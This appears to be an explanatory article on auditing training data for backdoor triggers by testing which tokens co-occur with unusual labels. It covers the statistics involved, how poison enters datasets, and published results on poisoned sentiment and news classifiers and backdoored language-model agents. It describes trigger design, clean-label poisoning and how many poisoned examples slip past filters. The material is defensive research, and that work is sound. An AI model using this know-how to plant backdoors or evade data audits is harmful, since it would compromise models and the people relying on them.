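# Auditing training data for backdoor triggers by testing which tokens go with unusual outputs

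## Poisoned training data and what an audit looks for

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves in a way they intend. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, in software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and its owner soon notices. Backdoor poisoning is harder to notice because it adds a behaviour, the backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger.

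An auditor can look for backdoors before training starts by counting how often each word in the data occurs in examples with a particular or unusual output. The auditor then flags words that occur in those examples far more often than expected by chance. This method doesn't require a trained model or a guess about the trigger.

### How a few planted reviews create a backdoor

A training example is one item from which a model learns. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as one row of features, possibly with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. In a collection of film reviews, each review is an example, and its label is "positive" or "negative". A model that trains on enough of these examples can label reviews it has never seen. Software splits each review into tokens, which are the units the auditor counts. A token is usually a word, but sometimes a piece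 of a word or a short run of words.

Suppose an attacker inserts the meaningless word "mb" into some favourable reviews and labels them all negative. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, using sentences such as "this movie is tasteful". The word "mb" is the trigger, "negative" is the target output (the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce), and each planted review is a poisoned example.

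Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. Hundreds of other reviews praise films in the same ordinary words as the planted reviews but carry the label "positive", so those words cannot account for the planted reviews' label, "negative". The token "mb" sets the planted reviews apart, so the easiest way to fit them is to treat "mb" as a sign of a negative review. This is what He and colleagues class as a spurious correlation, in which a model relies on a simple feature instead of learning the task. Spurious correlations also arise without attackers. For example, models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another have learned to answer "contradiction" wherever "nobody", "no" or "never" appears.

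Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned: if this phrase appears, do what the attacker chose. Ordinary testing will probably miss it. Hardly anybody writes the trigger "mb" in a real review, so testing on real reviews rarely activates the backdoor and the model's accuracy looks normal.

Backdoors can be hidden in much larger models in the same way. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1% or less. They then used only clean data to turn those models into agents that run commands on a computer. On requests without the trigger, the agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. After the first stage of training, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within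 one point of an unpoisoned model's. One trigger that worked was an ordinary file path with a company's name in it, so a trigger does not have to look odd.

### Wrong labels, right labels and no labels

The attacker in the "mb" case changes labels, which NIST calls label flipping. Someone who read the planted reviews carefully would notice praise labelled "negative". Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot this way because every example keeps a correct-looking label. NIST uses "clean-label" for attacks in which the attacker controls the examples but not the labels, as when people submit files to a security service that does its own labelling.

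In the film case, a clean-label attacker would put "mb" only into reviews that really are unfavourable. Every label is then correct, and someone reading the reviews one at a time would notice at most some odd typos. Counting labels across the whole collection still reveals the pattern, because "mb" occurs only with "negative" whether or not the labels are correct.

Labelled film reviews are the easiest data to audit because an auditor can count the labels. Language models also learn from two kinds of data that have no labels.

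Prompt-and-response pairs teach a model how to answer people. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) a chat model on such pairs. In the clean pairs, a refusal followed each harmful question. In the poisoned pairs, the question came with a trigger and the response complied. An auditor cannot tally these responses directly because they are free text. A rule, a classifier or another language model must first give each response a derived label, such as "refuses", "complies" or "unusual".

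Pretraining documents are the web pages, books and code from which a language model first learns to continue text. They are not divided into input and output. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents began as normal prose and turned to gibberish after the trigger. An auditor of that corpus would have to decide which part of each document to treat as the output before checking whether it was unusual.

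### How poison gets in

The public web is the most open route for poisoned data, since anyone can write on it and developers collect it in bulk. An attacker doesn't need a website and can comment on other people's pages instead. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied such comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They inserted test comments into stored copies of pages, without posting anything online. The copies came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much pretraining data.

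About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of what remained got through the filters that dataset builders use to remove junk. Multiplying these rates gives a comment planted on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent pretraining corpus. The filters removed poisoned pages at about the same rate as pages with their natural comments, 7.2% of which got through, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant.

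Attackers can also poison shared datasets. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Outside contributors can do the same to data that a company commissions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that organisations typically get instruction data from crowdsourcing or open-source communities and find it hard to vet. Souly and colleagues say attackers might infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but add that the practicality of this is much less studied.

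In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) as well as poisoned datasets. A data audit is little help with a checkpoint, because people who download one usually do not have the data it was trained on.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own models or simulating an attack. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) examines deliberate poisoning outside research settings. It traces the output of tools that opponents of AI have built against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, supplies website owners with false text and broken code to serve to AI crawlers. The others are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages.

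Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The researchers also found one tarpit page, collected in 2025, in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. So some deliberately planted bad data does reach web crawls and pretraining datasets. But these documents contain errors and nonsense, with no trigger tied to a target output, and Zhang and colleagues trained no model on them. They documented a route for poisoned data to enter training sets but did not find a backdoor in the wild.

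In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also tested a case closer to "mb". They took film reviews that earlier researchers had poisoned with rare-word triggers and ran them through three sets of filters that builders of pretraining data use. The poisoned reviews passed at the same rate as the clean originals. Such filters check things like length, language and repetition, so finding one strange word in a review takes a different kind of check.

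### Measuring the attack and the audit

Researchers use four rates to describe an attack and the audit meant to catch it. An invented collection of 1,000 film reviews illustrates each rate. Twenty of the reviews are poisoned. They praise a film, but they contain "mb" and are labeled "negative". The other 980 are clean, half positive and half negative.

The **poisoning rate** is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Published figures are not always comparable. He and colleagues poison 20% of their training examples, while Hu and colleagues measure the share of tokens instead. Souly and colleagues prefer to count poisoned documents, because they found that 250 were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes.

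The **attack success rate** is the share of triggered test inputs on which the trained model gives the target output. If the attacker adds "mb" to 50 new favourable reviews and the model classifies 45 of them as negative, the rate is 90%. This rate, too, depends on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest model with the file-path trigger, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

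The other two rates describe the audit, and for those the auditor has to count. Suppose that in two of the poisoned reviews the trigger stands at the end of a sentence, and the software takes "mb." with its full stop for a different token. The counts for three tokens might then look like this:

| Token | Reviews containing it | Of these, labelled negative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb | 18 | 18 | 100% |
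| unwatchable | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| film | 400 | 204 | 51% |

Of the 1,000 reviews, 510 are labeled "negative" (490 clean and 20 poisoned). This 51% is the base rate, written p0. If a token is unrelated to the label, roughly the same share of the reviews containing it should be negative, as is the case for "film". If "mb" were also unrelated to the label, all 18 reviews containing it would be negative about once in 180,000 tries. Auditors usually express the gap between a token's share and the base rate as a z-score, the number of standard errors between the two.

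Suppose the auditor flags every review that contains "mb" or "unwatchable", which is 25 reviews, 18 poisoned and 7 clean. The **miss rate**, the share of poisoned examples that the audit leaves in, is 2 out of 20, or 10%. The **false-alarm rate**, the share of clean examples that it flags, is 7 out of 980, or about 0.7%. He and colleagues call these the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, and they accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. That seems right when clean data is plentiful, because losing 7 of 980 clean reviews does the model little harm, while the poisoned reviews left in may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

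### The premises of the audit

An auditor can easily catch "mb" in a table of three rows. To trust the same count on a real corpus, the auditor has to accept five premises, any of which could be false.

1. *A backdoor needs a repeated link between trigger and output.* A single review with "mb" in it would probably teach the model nothing, so the attacker has to plant the pair again and again, and repetition is what a count can pick up.

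2. *The link shows in counts of single tokens.* The audit goes through the vocabulary one entry at a time. It finds "mb" because "mb" is an entry in the vocabulary and carries the whole signal by itself.

3. *The auditor can recognise an unusual output.* With film reviews this takes no effort, because the label is a column in the data. With free text, somebody or something has to judge each output first, and errors in the judging carry over into the counts.

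4. *The auditor sees enough of the data.* Eighteen negative reviews out of 18 is a striking result. An auditor who held only a tenth of the collection might see "mb" twice, and two negative reviews out of two would mean very little when half of all reviews are negative anyway.

5. *Natural tokens do not show links as strong.* He and colleagues start from the idea, which they take from earlier work on flawed datasets, that a legitimate feature should in theory be spread evenly across the labels. "Film" fits that description and "unwatchable" plainly does not. What the audit needs in practice is a gap between the strongest natural links and the planted ones, wide enough for a threshold to fit in between.

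## How the test measures whether a token and a label go together

An auditor who checks every token in a large vocabulary will find some striking counts by chance, so even 18 negative reviews out of 18 may not be conclusive. The audit therefore needs a z-score cut-off that accounts for how many counts the auditor checks.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) used the z-score to find words that offer a model a shortcut, not to detect attacks. He et al. adopted their test and their premise that legitimate words should be spread evenly across the labels, since even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

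### The audit step by step

The whole procedure needs one pass through the data and some arithmetic.

1. Split every example into tokens. Gardner and colleagues strip punctuation and split at spaces, which would put "mb" and "mb." under one entry.
2. For each token, count the examples that contain it. Call this number n.
3. Count how many of those n examples carry the label under test, and divide by n to get the token's share, p̂.
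4. Work out the base rate p0. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, take it from the training set itself, as do He and colleagues, so the auditor needs no clean data for comparison.
5. Convert the gap between p̂ and p0 into a z-score or a probability.
6. Set a cut-off that allows for the number of tokens tested.
7. Rank the tokens that pass it, then inspect or remove what lies behind them.

If there are several labels, the auditor repeats steps 3 to 5 for each. Gupta and colleagues keep a word's highest z-score across all labels.

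There are two ways to carry out the removal. He et al. discard every training example in which a flagged token occurs with its associated label. Gupta et al. delete the flagged words and keep the rest of each example. Deleting only the words keeps more data but leaves flipped labels in place, so a review that praises a film would stay in the training set labeled as negative. Both methods run without human help, but if the list of flagged tokens is short, a person can first read a few examples for each token and take harmless ones off the list.

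### Where the z-score comes from

Suppose a token has nothing to do with the label. Each of the n examples that contain it then carries the label with probability p0, like the toss of a weighted coin. The number of examples with the label follows a binomial distribution, with mean n·p0 and variance n·p0(1 − p0). Dividing by n turns the number into a share, which has mean p0 and variance p0(1 − p0)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the share and the base rate when only chance is at work. Dividing the observed gap by it gives the z-score:

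z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 reviews, half of them negative. The trigger "mb" occurs in 100 reviews, all negative. The gap from the 50% base rate is 0.5 and the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so z = 10. The word "great" occurs in 1,000 reviews, 80% of them positive. Its gap is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.0158, so z is about 19, and this harmless word ranks above the trigger.

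This happens because, for a fixed share, z grows with the square root of the sample size n, so four times as many examples double the score. Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of how an ordinary word gets a lopsided share. In their model, the people assembling a balanced dataset reject a fraction r of the examples in which the word appears with the "wrong" label, and draw new ones. The word's share then settles at 1/(2 − r), which gives the 80% share of "great" when r = 0.75 and the 100% share of "mb" when r = 1.

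Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. The share of positive reviews stays at 80% and z keeps climbing. Even a word whose reviews are 51% positive will reach a z-score of 5 once it has occurred in 62,500 reviews. Kilgarriff (2005) argues in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that people never choose words at random, so with enough text a test will almost always reject randomness. A high z-score rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether an attacker or ordinary English usage produced the association.

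### Allowing for thousands of tokens

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. An auditor who tests at the 0.01 level accepts a 1% risk of flagging a token that has no link to the label. That risk is tolerable for one token, but Gardner and colleagues tested a vocabulary of 28,000, and testing that many at the same level would flag about 280 unrelated tokens.

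The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This gives 0.01/28,000, which is about 0.00000036, or one in 2.8 million, and corresponds to a z-score cut-off of about 4.96. "Mb" has a z-score of 10, well above the cut-off. The correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability that even one unrelated token passes the test, to 1% for the whole vocabulary. The cut-off rises slowly as the number of tests grows. Testing every token against both "negative" and "positive" takes 56,000 tests and raises it only to about 5.09.

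Rearranging the formula for a given cut-off gives the share of a token's reviews that must have the same label for the test to flag the token. With balanced labels and a cut-off of 4.96, that share is 0.5 + 4.96/(2√n), where n is the number of reviews containing the token. If a token appears in 100 reviews, about 75% of them must be negative, compared with about 58% if it appears in 1,000.

False-discovery control is more lenient because it accepts some false flags and limits only their proportion among all flags. Moore illustrates the reasoning in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* with 500,000 English sentences and their French translations. Many words occurred only once in their language. By chance alone, about 782 pairs of these words, one English and one French, should have appeared in a sentence and its translation. The actual number was 19,312, so roughly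 4% of the observed pairs were noise. An auditor can estimate the proportion of false flags at any cut-off by dividing the number of tokens that chance should put above it by the number actually there.

The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sets the cut-off from the data. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which the p-value is no greater than i·q/m, where q is the tolerable proportion of false flags. The auditor then flags every token up to that position. If q is 5% and 1,000 of the 28,000 tokens are flagged, the cut-off is 0.0018, which is 5,000 times looser than Bonferroni's. A token could then be flagged with as few as 10 reviews if all of them were negative.

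Most of those 1,000 tokens would be words like "great" and "awful", which do go with a label. The procedure counts them as true discoveries, and the cut-off becomes looser as their number grows. The 5% applies only to tokens with no link to the label, about 50 in this case, and doesn't measure how many of the other 950 an attacker planted. Bonferroni therefore seems safer when software deletes whatever it flags. False-discovery control seems better when a person will read the list and would rather see too many tokens than miss a rare trigger.

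Both calculations can be improved where tokens overlap. Words often appear together, so 28,000 tests amount to fewer independent chances of error than the Bonferroni correction assumes. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015) account for this by randomly reassigning the labels among the examples, recomputing every p-value and recording the smallest. After 1,000 shuffles, the tenth-smallest of these minima is roughly the cut-off that holds the family-wise error rate to 1%. Each shuffle preserves the overlaps between words because only the labels move. The method takes a lot of computing time, since reliable results require 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles.

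### Ranking by strength instead of evidence

Before 2021, researchers looking for shortcuts in datasets often used pointwise mutual information (PMI). The PMI of a token and a label is the logarithm of p̂/p0, the label's frequency among examples with the token divided by its frequency among all examples. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of one bit means the label is twice as common among examples with the token as among all examples.

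| Token | Reviews containing it | Share with the label | z-score | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mb | 100 | 100% negative | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| great | 1,000 | 80% positive | 19.0 | 0.68 |
| film | 4,000 | 51% negative | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| a word seen once | 1 | 100% negative | 1.0 | 1.00 |

PMI ranks "mb" above "great", as an auditor would want. But it gives the same score to every misspelling and surname whose only occurrence is in a negative review, and there may be thousands of those. Gardner and colleagues note that earlier studies avoided this problem by using arbitrary minimum counts.

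A gentler fix is to reduce the scores of rare tokens. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) describes one such discount for pairs of words, which also works for a word and a label. It multiplies PMI by f/(f + 1), where f is the number of times the two occur together, and then by the same fraction calculated from the total count of whichever is rarer. "Mb" drops only from 1 bit to 0.98 and "great" stays at 0.68, while the word seen once drops to 0.25. The trigger is now the only token with the top score. However, the discount doesn't account for chance. A token with 10 reviews, all negative, would score 0.83 and beat "great", although one in 1,024 unrelated tokens of that frequency would have only negative reviews by chance.

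An auditor can use both measures by first dropping every token whose count could be due to chance, then ranking the rest by share or PMI. In the table, this leaves "mb" first and "great" second. The method would not distinguish "mb" from an insult that occurs only in negative reviews.

Changing the significance test does not improve the ranking. The exact probability of 100 negative reviews out of 100 is about one in 10^30, and the probability for "great" is more than 50 orders of magnitude smaller. The same problem occurs in methods that do not rely on counting. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examines trained models instead of data, and scores candidate phrases by how strongly they push a model towards a label. In a sentiment model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", ordinary positive words dominated the top of the list and hid the real trigger. The most extreme score in that model, −0.999, was hardly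 different from the −0.9967 in a clean model.

*SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary model on a balanced part of the suspect data, measures how much each token influences that model's answers, and combines each token's results across all examples with the target label. This loses the main convenience of counting, which needs no model. Like counting, the method relies on planted links being stronger and more consistent than natural ones.

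### Why rare tokens need an exact test

To turn the z-score into a probability, the auditor approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution, which is accurate only when n is large enough. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) gives the usual rule that the approximation is good when n·p0(1 − p0) is above 5. With balanced labels, a token has to occur in more than 20 examples to meet this rule. If only 1% of the outputs are unusual, it has to occur in more than 505.

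Few tokens are that common. In Moore's half-million English sentences, 60.5% of the distinct words occurred five times or fewer and 32.8% only once.

Below the limit, the errors become enormous. Dunning calculates the chance of seeing a word at least once in a sample of 100 words when the expected number is 0.01. The correct probability is 0.0099, but the normal approximation gives a figure about 10^20 times too small, which makes an ordinary coincidence look almost impossible.

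In an audit for unusual outputs, the z-score can flag rare tokens that appear with those outputs by chance. If the base rate is 1%, a token that occurs only once, in an example with an unusual output, has a z-score of √99, or 9.95, which is twice the Bonferroni cut-off. Yet the true probability of this coincidence is 1%. If a third of a 28,000-token vocabulary occurs only once, about 90 such tokens will appear in examples with unusual outputs by chance, and the z-score will flag them all.

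An exact test avoids the approximation by adding up the probabilities themselves. Two versions are in common use. The binomial test takes p0 as known and sums the probabilities of k or more labelled examples out of n. Fisher's exact test starts from a table of four counts: examples with and without the token, split by whether they carry the label. It holds the totals fixed. If K of the N examples carry the label, the probability that exactly k of the token's n examples do so is

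C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The p-value is the sum of this over k and every higher number that is possible. In a large collection the two tests give almost the same answer.

Dunning recommends a different remedy, the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how well the counts fit one shared rate with how well they fit two separate rates. It does far better than the z-score for rare words. Exact tests were thought too slow for large samples in 1993, but they no longer are. When Moore ran both tests on the half-million sentence pairs, Fisher's exact test took only 16% longer than the likelihood ratio (66.7 minutes against 57.4), and the likelihood ratio underestimated the noise by as much as a factor of eight at some cut-offs. An auditor therefore has little reason to use the approximation instead of the exact test.

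### The fewest occurrences that can count

A token cannot do better than to have every one of its examples carry the label. The exact probability of that, for an unrelated token, is p0 multiplied by itself n times. For the token to pass, this has to be no larger than the corrected level, α/m, where α is the original level and m the number of tests. Solving for n gives

n ≥ log(m/α) / log(1/p0)

With 28,000 tokens and a level of 0.01, m/α is 2.8 million. At a base rate of one half, the formula gives 21.4, so the token has to occur in at least 22 examples. At a base rate of 1%, it gives 3.2, so four examples are enough.

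| Base rate | Fewest examples, exact test | Fewest examples, z above 4.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 25 |
| 33% | 14 | 13 |
| 10% | 7 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 1 |

The last column shows the normal approximation at work. It is slightly too strict for balanced labels and much too lax for rare ones.

A rare output helps the auditor because it is less likely to appear with a token by chance. One example with a 1-in-100 output carries as much evidence as 6.6 examples with a 1-in-2 label. An attacker who wants "mb" to produce a negative review can hide the poisoned examples among thousands of honest negative reviews. Hiding them is much harder if the trigger produces something that models hardly ever do, provided the auditor can recognise and label that output. With a vocabulary of 28,000, the 18 reviews from the smaller collection would not be enough evidence, even though all of them were negative,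 but 18 examples of an output that occurs 1% of the time would be more than enough.

These are minimums for a perfect record. Any clean example that contains the token and lacks the label pushes the required number up.

The auditor can require slightly fewer negative reviews without raising the chosen error level. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) uses an observation by the statistician Tarone that a pattern below a certain frequency can never reach significance, whatever labels it has, so the test need not correct for it. Under the resulting rule, given in *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020), the auditor uses the largest cut-off that, when multiplied by the number of patterns able to reach it, stays within the chosen level. Suppose only 4,000 of the 28,000 tokens occur in 19 or more reviews. The auditor can then divide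 0.01 by 4,000, and with balanced labels 19 negative reviews are enough instead of 22.

*CKBP v2* (2023) runs the z-test on a dataset of commonsense statements that are either plausible or implausible. It ignores words with fewer than 20 occurrences but still divides the significance level by 3,852, the number of words in the whole vocabulary, which makes the test stricter than it has to be.

### What counts as one observation

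Everything so far treats the n examples as separate tosses of the coin. Whether they are depends on what the auditor counts.

Gardner et al. count every appearance of a word, so a review that contains a word three times adds three to n. Gupta et al. and He et al. count examples, so the same review adds one. The difference is small for short sentences but matters in longer texts. If one long negative review mentions a character called Matilda 25 times and no other review mentions her, counting appearances gives her name a z-score of 5 and flags it, while counting examples gives it a z-score of 1.

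Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, compared fiction by men and women in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. The name Matilda occurred 408 times in the men's books and 169 times in the women's. Two standard tests that treat each word as independent gave p-values below 0.0001 for this difference, but all 408 uses came from one book. When the researchers compared frequencies text by text, the p-values ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, depending on the test, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They recommend using each text, rather than each word, as the unit of analysis.

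Counting examples solves this problem for an audit but leaves an equally serious one, because web data contains many copies of the same text. If one negative review appears on 25 websites, every unusual word in it will occur in 25 examples, all negative, and reach a z-score of 5, even though the copies amount to only one independent observation. Reviews by the same author, or pages built from the same template, cause a milder version of the problem.

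The simplest solution is to remove duplicates before counting, but the developer must also train on the deduplicated data. Otherwise, an example that an attacker copied 25 times would count once in the audit and 25 times in training.

Shuffling also helps when copies are only approximate. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) compares word frequencies in two collections by shuffling whole documents between them, so that all the uses of a word in one document move together. This removes the false positives that come from words concentrated in a few documents, and it works with practically any score. An auditor could also move all the pages from one website, or all the near-copies of one text, as a block.

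The auditor must also decide whether to count pairs of neighbouring words. Pairs can reveal a trigger phrase made of common words, none of which stands out alone, but they are a poor substitute for single words. He et al. tried both on a collection of film reviews. Against a trigger that was a whole inserted sentence, the two worked about equally well, with an attack success rate after filtering of 3.0% for single words and 3.5% for pairs. Against rare words inserted at random places, filtering with single words cut the rate to 9.4%, while filtering with pairs left it at 100%. A randomly placed word like "mb" has different neighbours each time, so its occurrences are spread over many pairs, each too rare to notice.

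Testing pairs of tokens also increases the number of tests. A vocabulary of 28,000 tokens allows 784 million ordered pairs. Correcting for all of them raises the minimum number of examples from 22 to 37 when the labels are balanced, but only from four to six when the base rate is 1%. In practice, the auditor only needs to correct for pairs that occur often enough to test, which are a small fraction of the total.

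## Finding poisoned examples and disabling the backdoor: results on labelled datasets

An audit that misses only a few poisoned examples can still fail to protect the model, which may learn the backdoor from them. Researchers therefore measure the audit's miss rate, then train a model on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate.

He and colleagues reported both figures in 2023. At the time, text classifiers were usually fine-tuned copies of BERT, a small language model by today's standards.

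### Four datasets and three kinds of trigger

The experiments used four English datasets. SST-2 has 67,349 film-review snippets labelled positive or negative, and OLID has 11,916 posts labelled offensive or not offensive. AG News has 108,000 news items on four topics. QNLI has 100,000 pairs of a question and a sentence, labelled by whether the sentence contains the answer.

The researchers poisoned 20% of the training examples in each dataset. One attack inserted one, three or five rare words, such as "mb" and "cf", at random places. Another inserted a fixed sentence, "I watched this movie" in SST-2 and "no cross, no crown" in the other datasets. The third used a sentence structure as the trigger, with software paraphrasing each poisoned example so that it opened with a subordinate clause. The paraphrases were often poor. For example, "it's a charming and often affecting journey" became "when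 he's charming, he's charming".

He and colleagues calculated every token's z-score and used the distribution of those scores to choose a cut-off. They treated tokens about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean score as suspicious and discarded the examples containing them. This is much stricter than testing whether chance could explain a token's count, because it compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary, where words like "great" already have high scores.

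A poisoning rate of 20% makes rare words very easy to find this way. In SST-2, that is about 13,500 poisoned snippets, so each of the five rare words would occur in roughly 6,000 of them, all labelled negative. With balanced labels, each word's z-score would be about 77.

The table gives the miss rate of the word filter, followed by its false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
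|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |
| OLID | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 3.9% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| AG News | 0.0% / 3.6% | 0.0% / 5.5% | 25.9% / 12.1% |
| QNLI | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 2.9% false alarms, 0.5% missed |

The word filter caught every poisoned example with an inserted word or sentence. It raised few false alarms when the triggers were rare words, which hardly occur in clean text. It raised many more when the trigger was the fixed sentence in SST-2, probably because "I", "this" and "movie" are common in clean negative reviews, which the filter also discarded.

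Counting words caught most of the structure-based poison, which is more surprising because the attacker inserted no particular word. But the paraphrases share some vocabulary, since clauses of this kind tend to begin with "when" or "if". This overlap was not enough on AG News, where the filter missed about a quarter of the poisoned items.

He and colleagues also built a syntax filter. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, and the filter counts each path from the root to a word's part of speech as a token. On its own, this filter missed between 49.4% and 84.0% of the examples with rare words, but it was better than the word filter at finding AG News examples whose trigger was a sentence structure, missing 8.0% of them. Running the syntax filter first and the word filter second reduced that rate to 7.2%, and the combination still missed none of the examples with inserted words or sentences.

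However, false alarms also increased, with rates ranging from 3.5% to 37.6%. After both filters, between 55.6% and 80.8% of each training set remained. Accuracy on clean test data fell by less than 0.2 points on average, so these datasets evidently contained more examples than necessary. A developer with a small or expensive dataset might not accept losing that much data.

### Comparison with methods that look inside the model

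The main alternatives in 2023 took a model already trained on the suspect data and examined its internal representations, the numbers it computes for each example. The assumption was that these numbers would differ between poisoned and clean examples.

One such method, based on principal component analysis, missed more than half of the poisoned examples in every test. Another, which grouped the representations into clusters, missed at most 7.7% on SST-2 but at least 99.2% on AG News. DAN, which measures how far each example lies from a set of known clean ones, missed at most 2.4% in eleven of the twelve tests, but in the other it missed 80.9% of the structure-based poison in SST-2.

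DAN was therefore competitive with counting, and it beat the combined filter on AG News. But it needs clean reference data and a model already trained on the poisoned data. Counting needs neither, and it also held up better when He and colleagues reduced the amount of poison. With structure-based poison in QNLI, DAN's miss rate rose from 2.4% at 20% poisoning to 71.8% at 1%, and clustering's rose from 2.6% to 99.3%. The word filter's miss rate never exceeded 0.7%.

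### Why removing most of the poison may not be enough

Even a clean model gets some test inputs wrong, so a defence can't realistically reduce the attack success rate to zero. He and colleagues estimated the lowest realistic rate by giving triggered inputs to models trained on clean data. When the triggers were rare words, this rate was 0.6% on AG News, 9.0% on SST-2 and 32.6% on OLID. When the trigger was sentence structure, it was 59.0% on OLID, perhaps because the clumsy paraphrases had removed whatever made the posts offensive.

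Without a defence, attacks that inserted words or sentences succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. With the combined filter, the attack success rate on all four datasets fell to within 1.5 percentage points of the rate expected from a clean model's ordinary mistakes. The rate on OLID was still 32.8%, but a clean model would have made nearly as many mistakes, so this does not mean the defence failed.

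By contrast, the structure attack on AG News still succeeded 99.5% of the time after the combined filter had removed 92.8% of the poisoned items, compared with 99.8% without any filter. Enough poisoned items remained for BERT to learn the backdoor. Of the 21,600 poisoned items (20% of 108,000), about 1,560 were left. They made up roughly 2% of the filtered training set, and all of them linked the same structure to the label "sports".

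The same calculation for other results in the study roughly shows how few poisoned examples an attack needs. The numbers left over are approximate.

| Dataset and trigger | Filter | Missed | Poisoned examples left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, structure | Words and syntax | 7.2% | 1,560 | 99.5% |
| AG News, structure | DAN | 1.1% | 240 | 5.8% |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | Clustering | 2.5% | 340 | 100.0% |
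| QNLI, structure | Clustering | 2.6% | 520 | 35.3% |
| QNLI, structure | Words and syntax | 0.5% | 100 | 19.1% |

On AG News, the attack still worked with 1,560 poisoned examples left in the data but failed with 240. On SST-2, 340 examples with a fixed sentence as the trigger were enough for the attack to succeed every time, while on QNLI, 520 examples with a structure as the trigger gave a success rate of only 35.3%. So the share of poisoned examples that a filter can safely miss varies. An easily learned trigger needs fewer examples, and which examples the filter misses may matter as well as how many.

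How well a backdoor survives filtering also depends on the model trained on the data. He and colleagues trained four models on QNLI after filtering it. The structure attack succeeded 19.1% of the time on the base version of BERT and 15.5% on the large version. On RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, it succeeded 60.3% of the time on the base version and 51.7% on the large version. The filter's miss rate was the same in all four cases because it works only on the data. An auditor who tested the filtered data only on BERT would therefore have underestimated the attack's success on RoBERTa.

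### Smaller amounts of poison

He and colleagues repeated the structure attack with less poisoned data and used only the word filter against it. The number of poisoned examples left after filtering is again calculated from the miss rate.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Missed | Poisoned examples left | Attack success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1% | 17.1% | 115 | 75.6% | 38.2% |
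| SST-2 | 5% | 0.7% | 24 | 91.1% | 20.8% |
| SST-2 | 10% | 0.5% | 34 | 93.4% | 23.9% |
| SST-2 | 20% | 1.2% | 162 | 95.9% | 37.3% |
| QNLI | 1% | 0.4% | 4 | 87.1% | 4.4% |
| QNLI | 5% | 0.7% | 35 | 96.2% | 5.3% |
| QNLI | 10% | 0.5% | 50 | 98.0% | 7.2% |
| QNLI | 20% | 0.5% | 100 | 99.1% | 19.6% |

At 1% poisoning on SST-2, the filter missed 17.1% of the poisoned snippets, far more than at any higher poisoning rate. This is probably because clean reviews also contain words such as "when", and these words stood out less with only about 670 poisoned snippets.

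Yet the attack succeeded about as often there as at 20% poisoning, where the filter missed only 1.2%. Both filters left between 100 and 200 poisoned snippets in the data. Across the table, attack success follows the number of poisoned snippets left much more closely than it follows the miss rate. Souly and colleagues likewise found, in much larger models, that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

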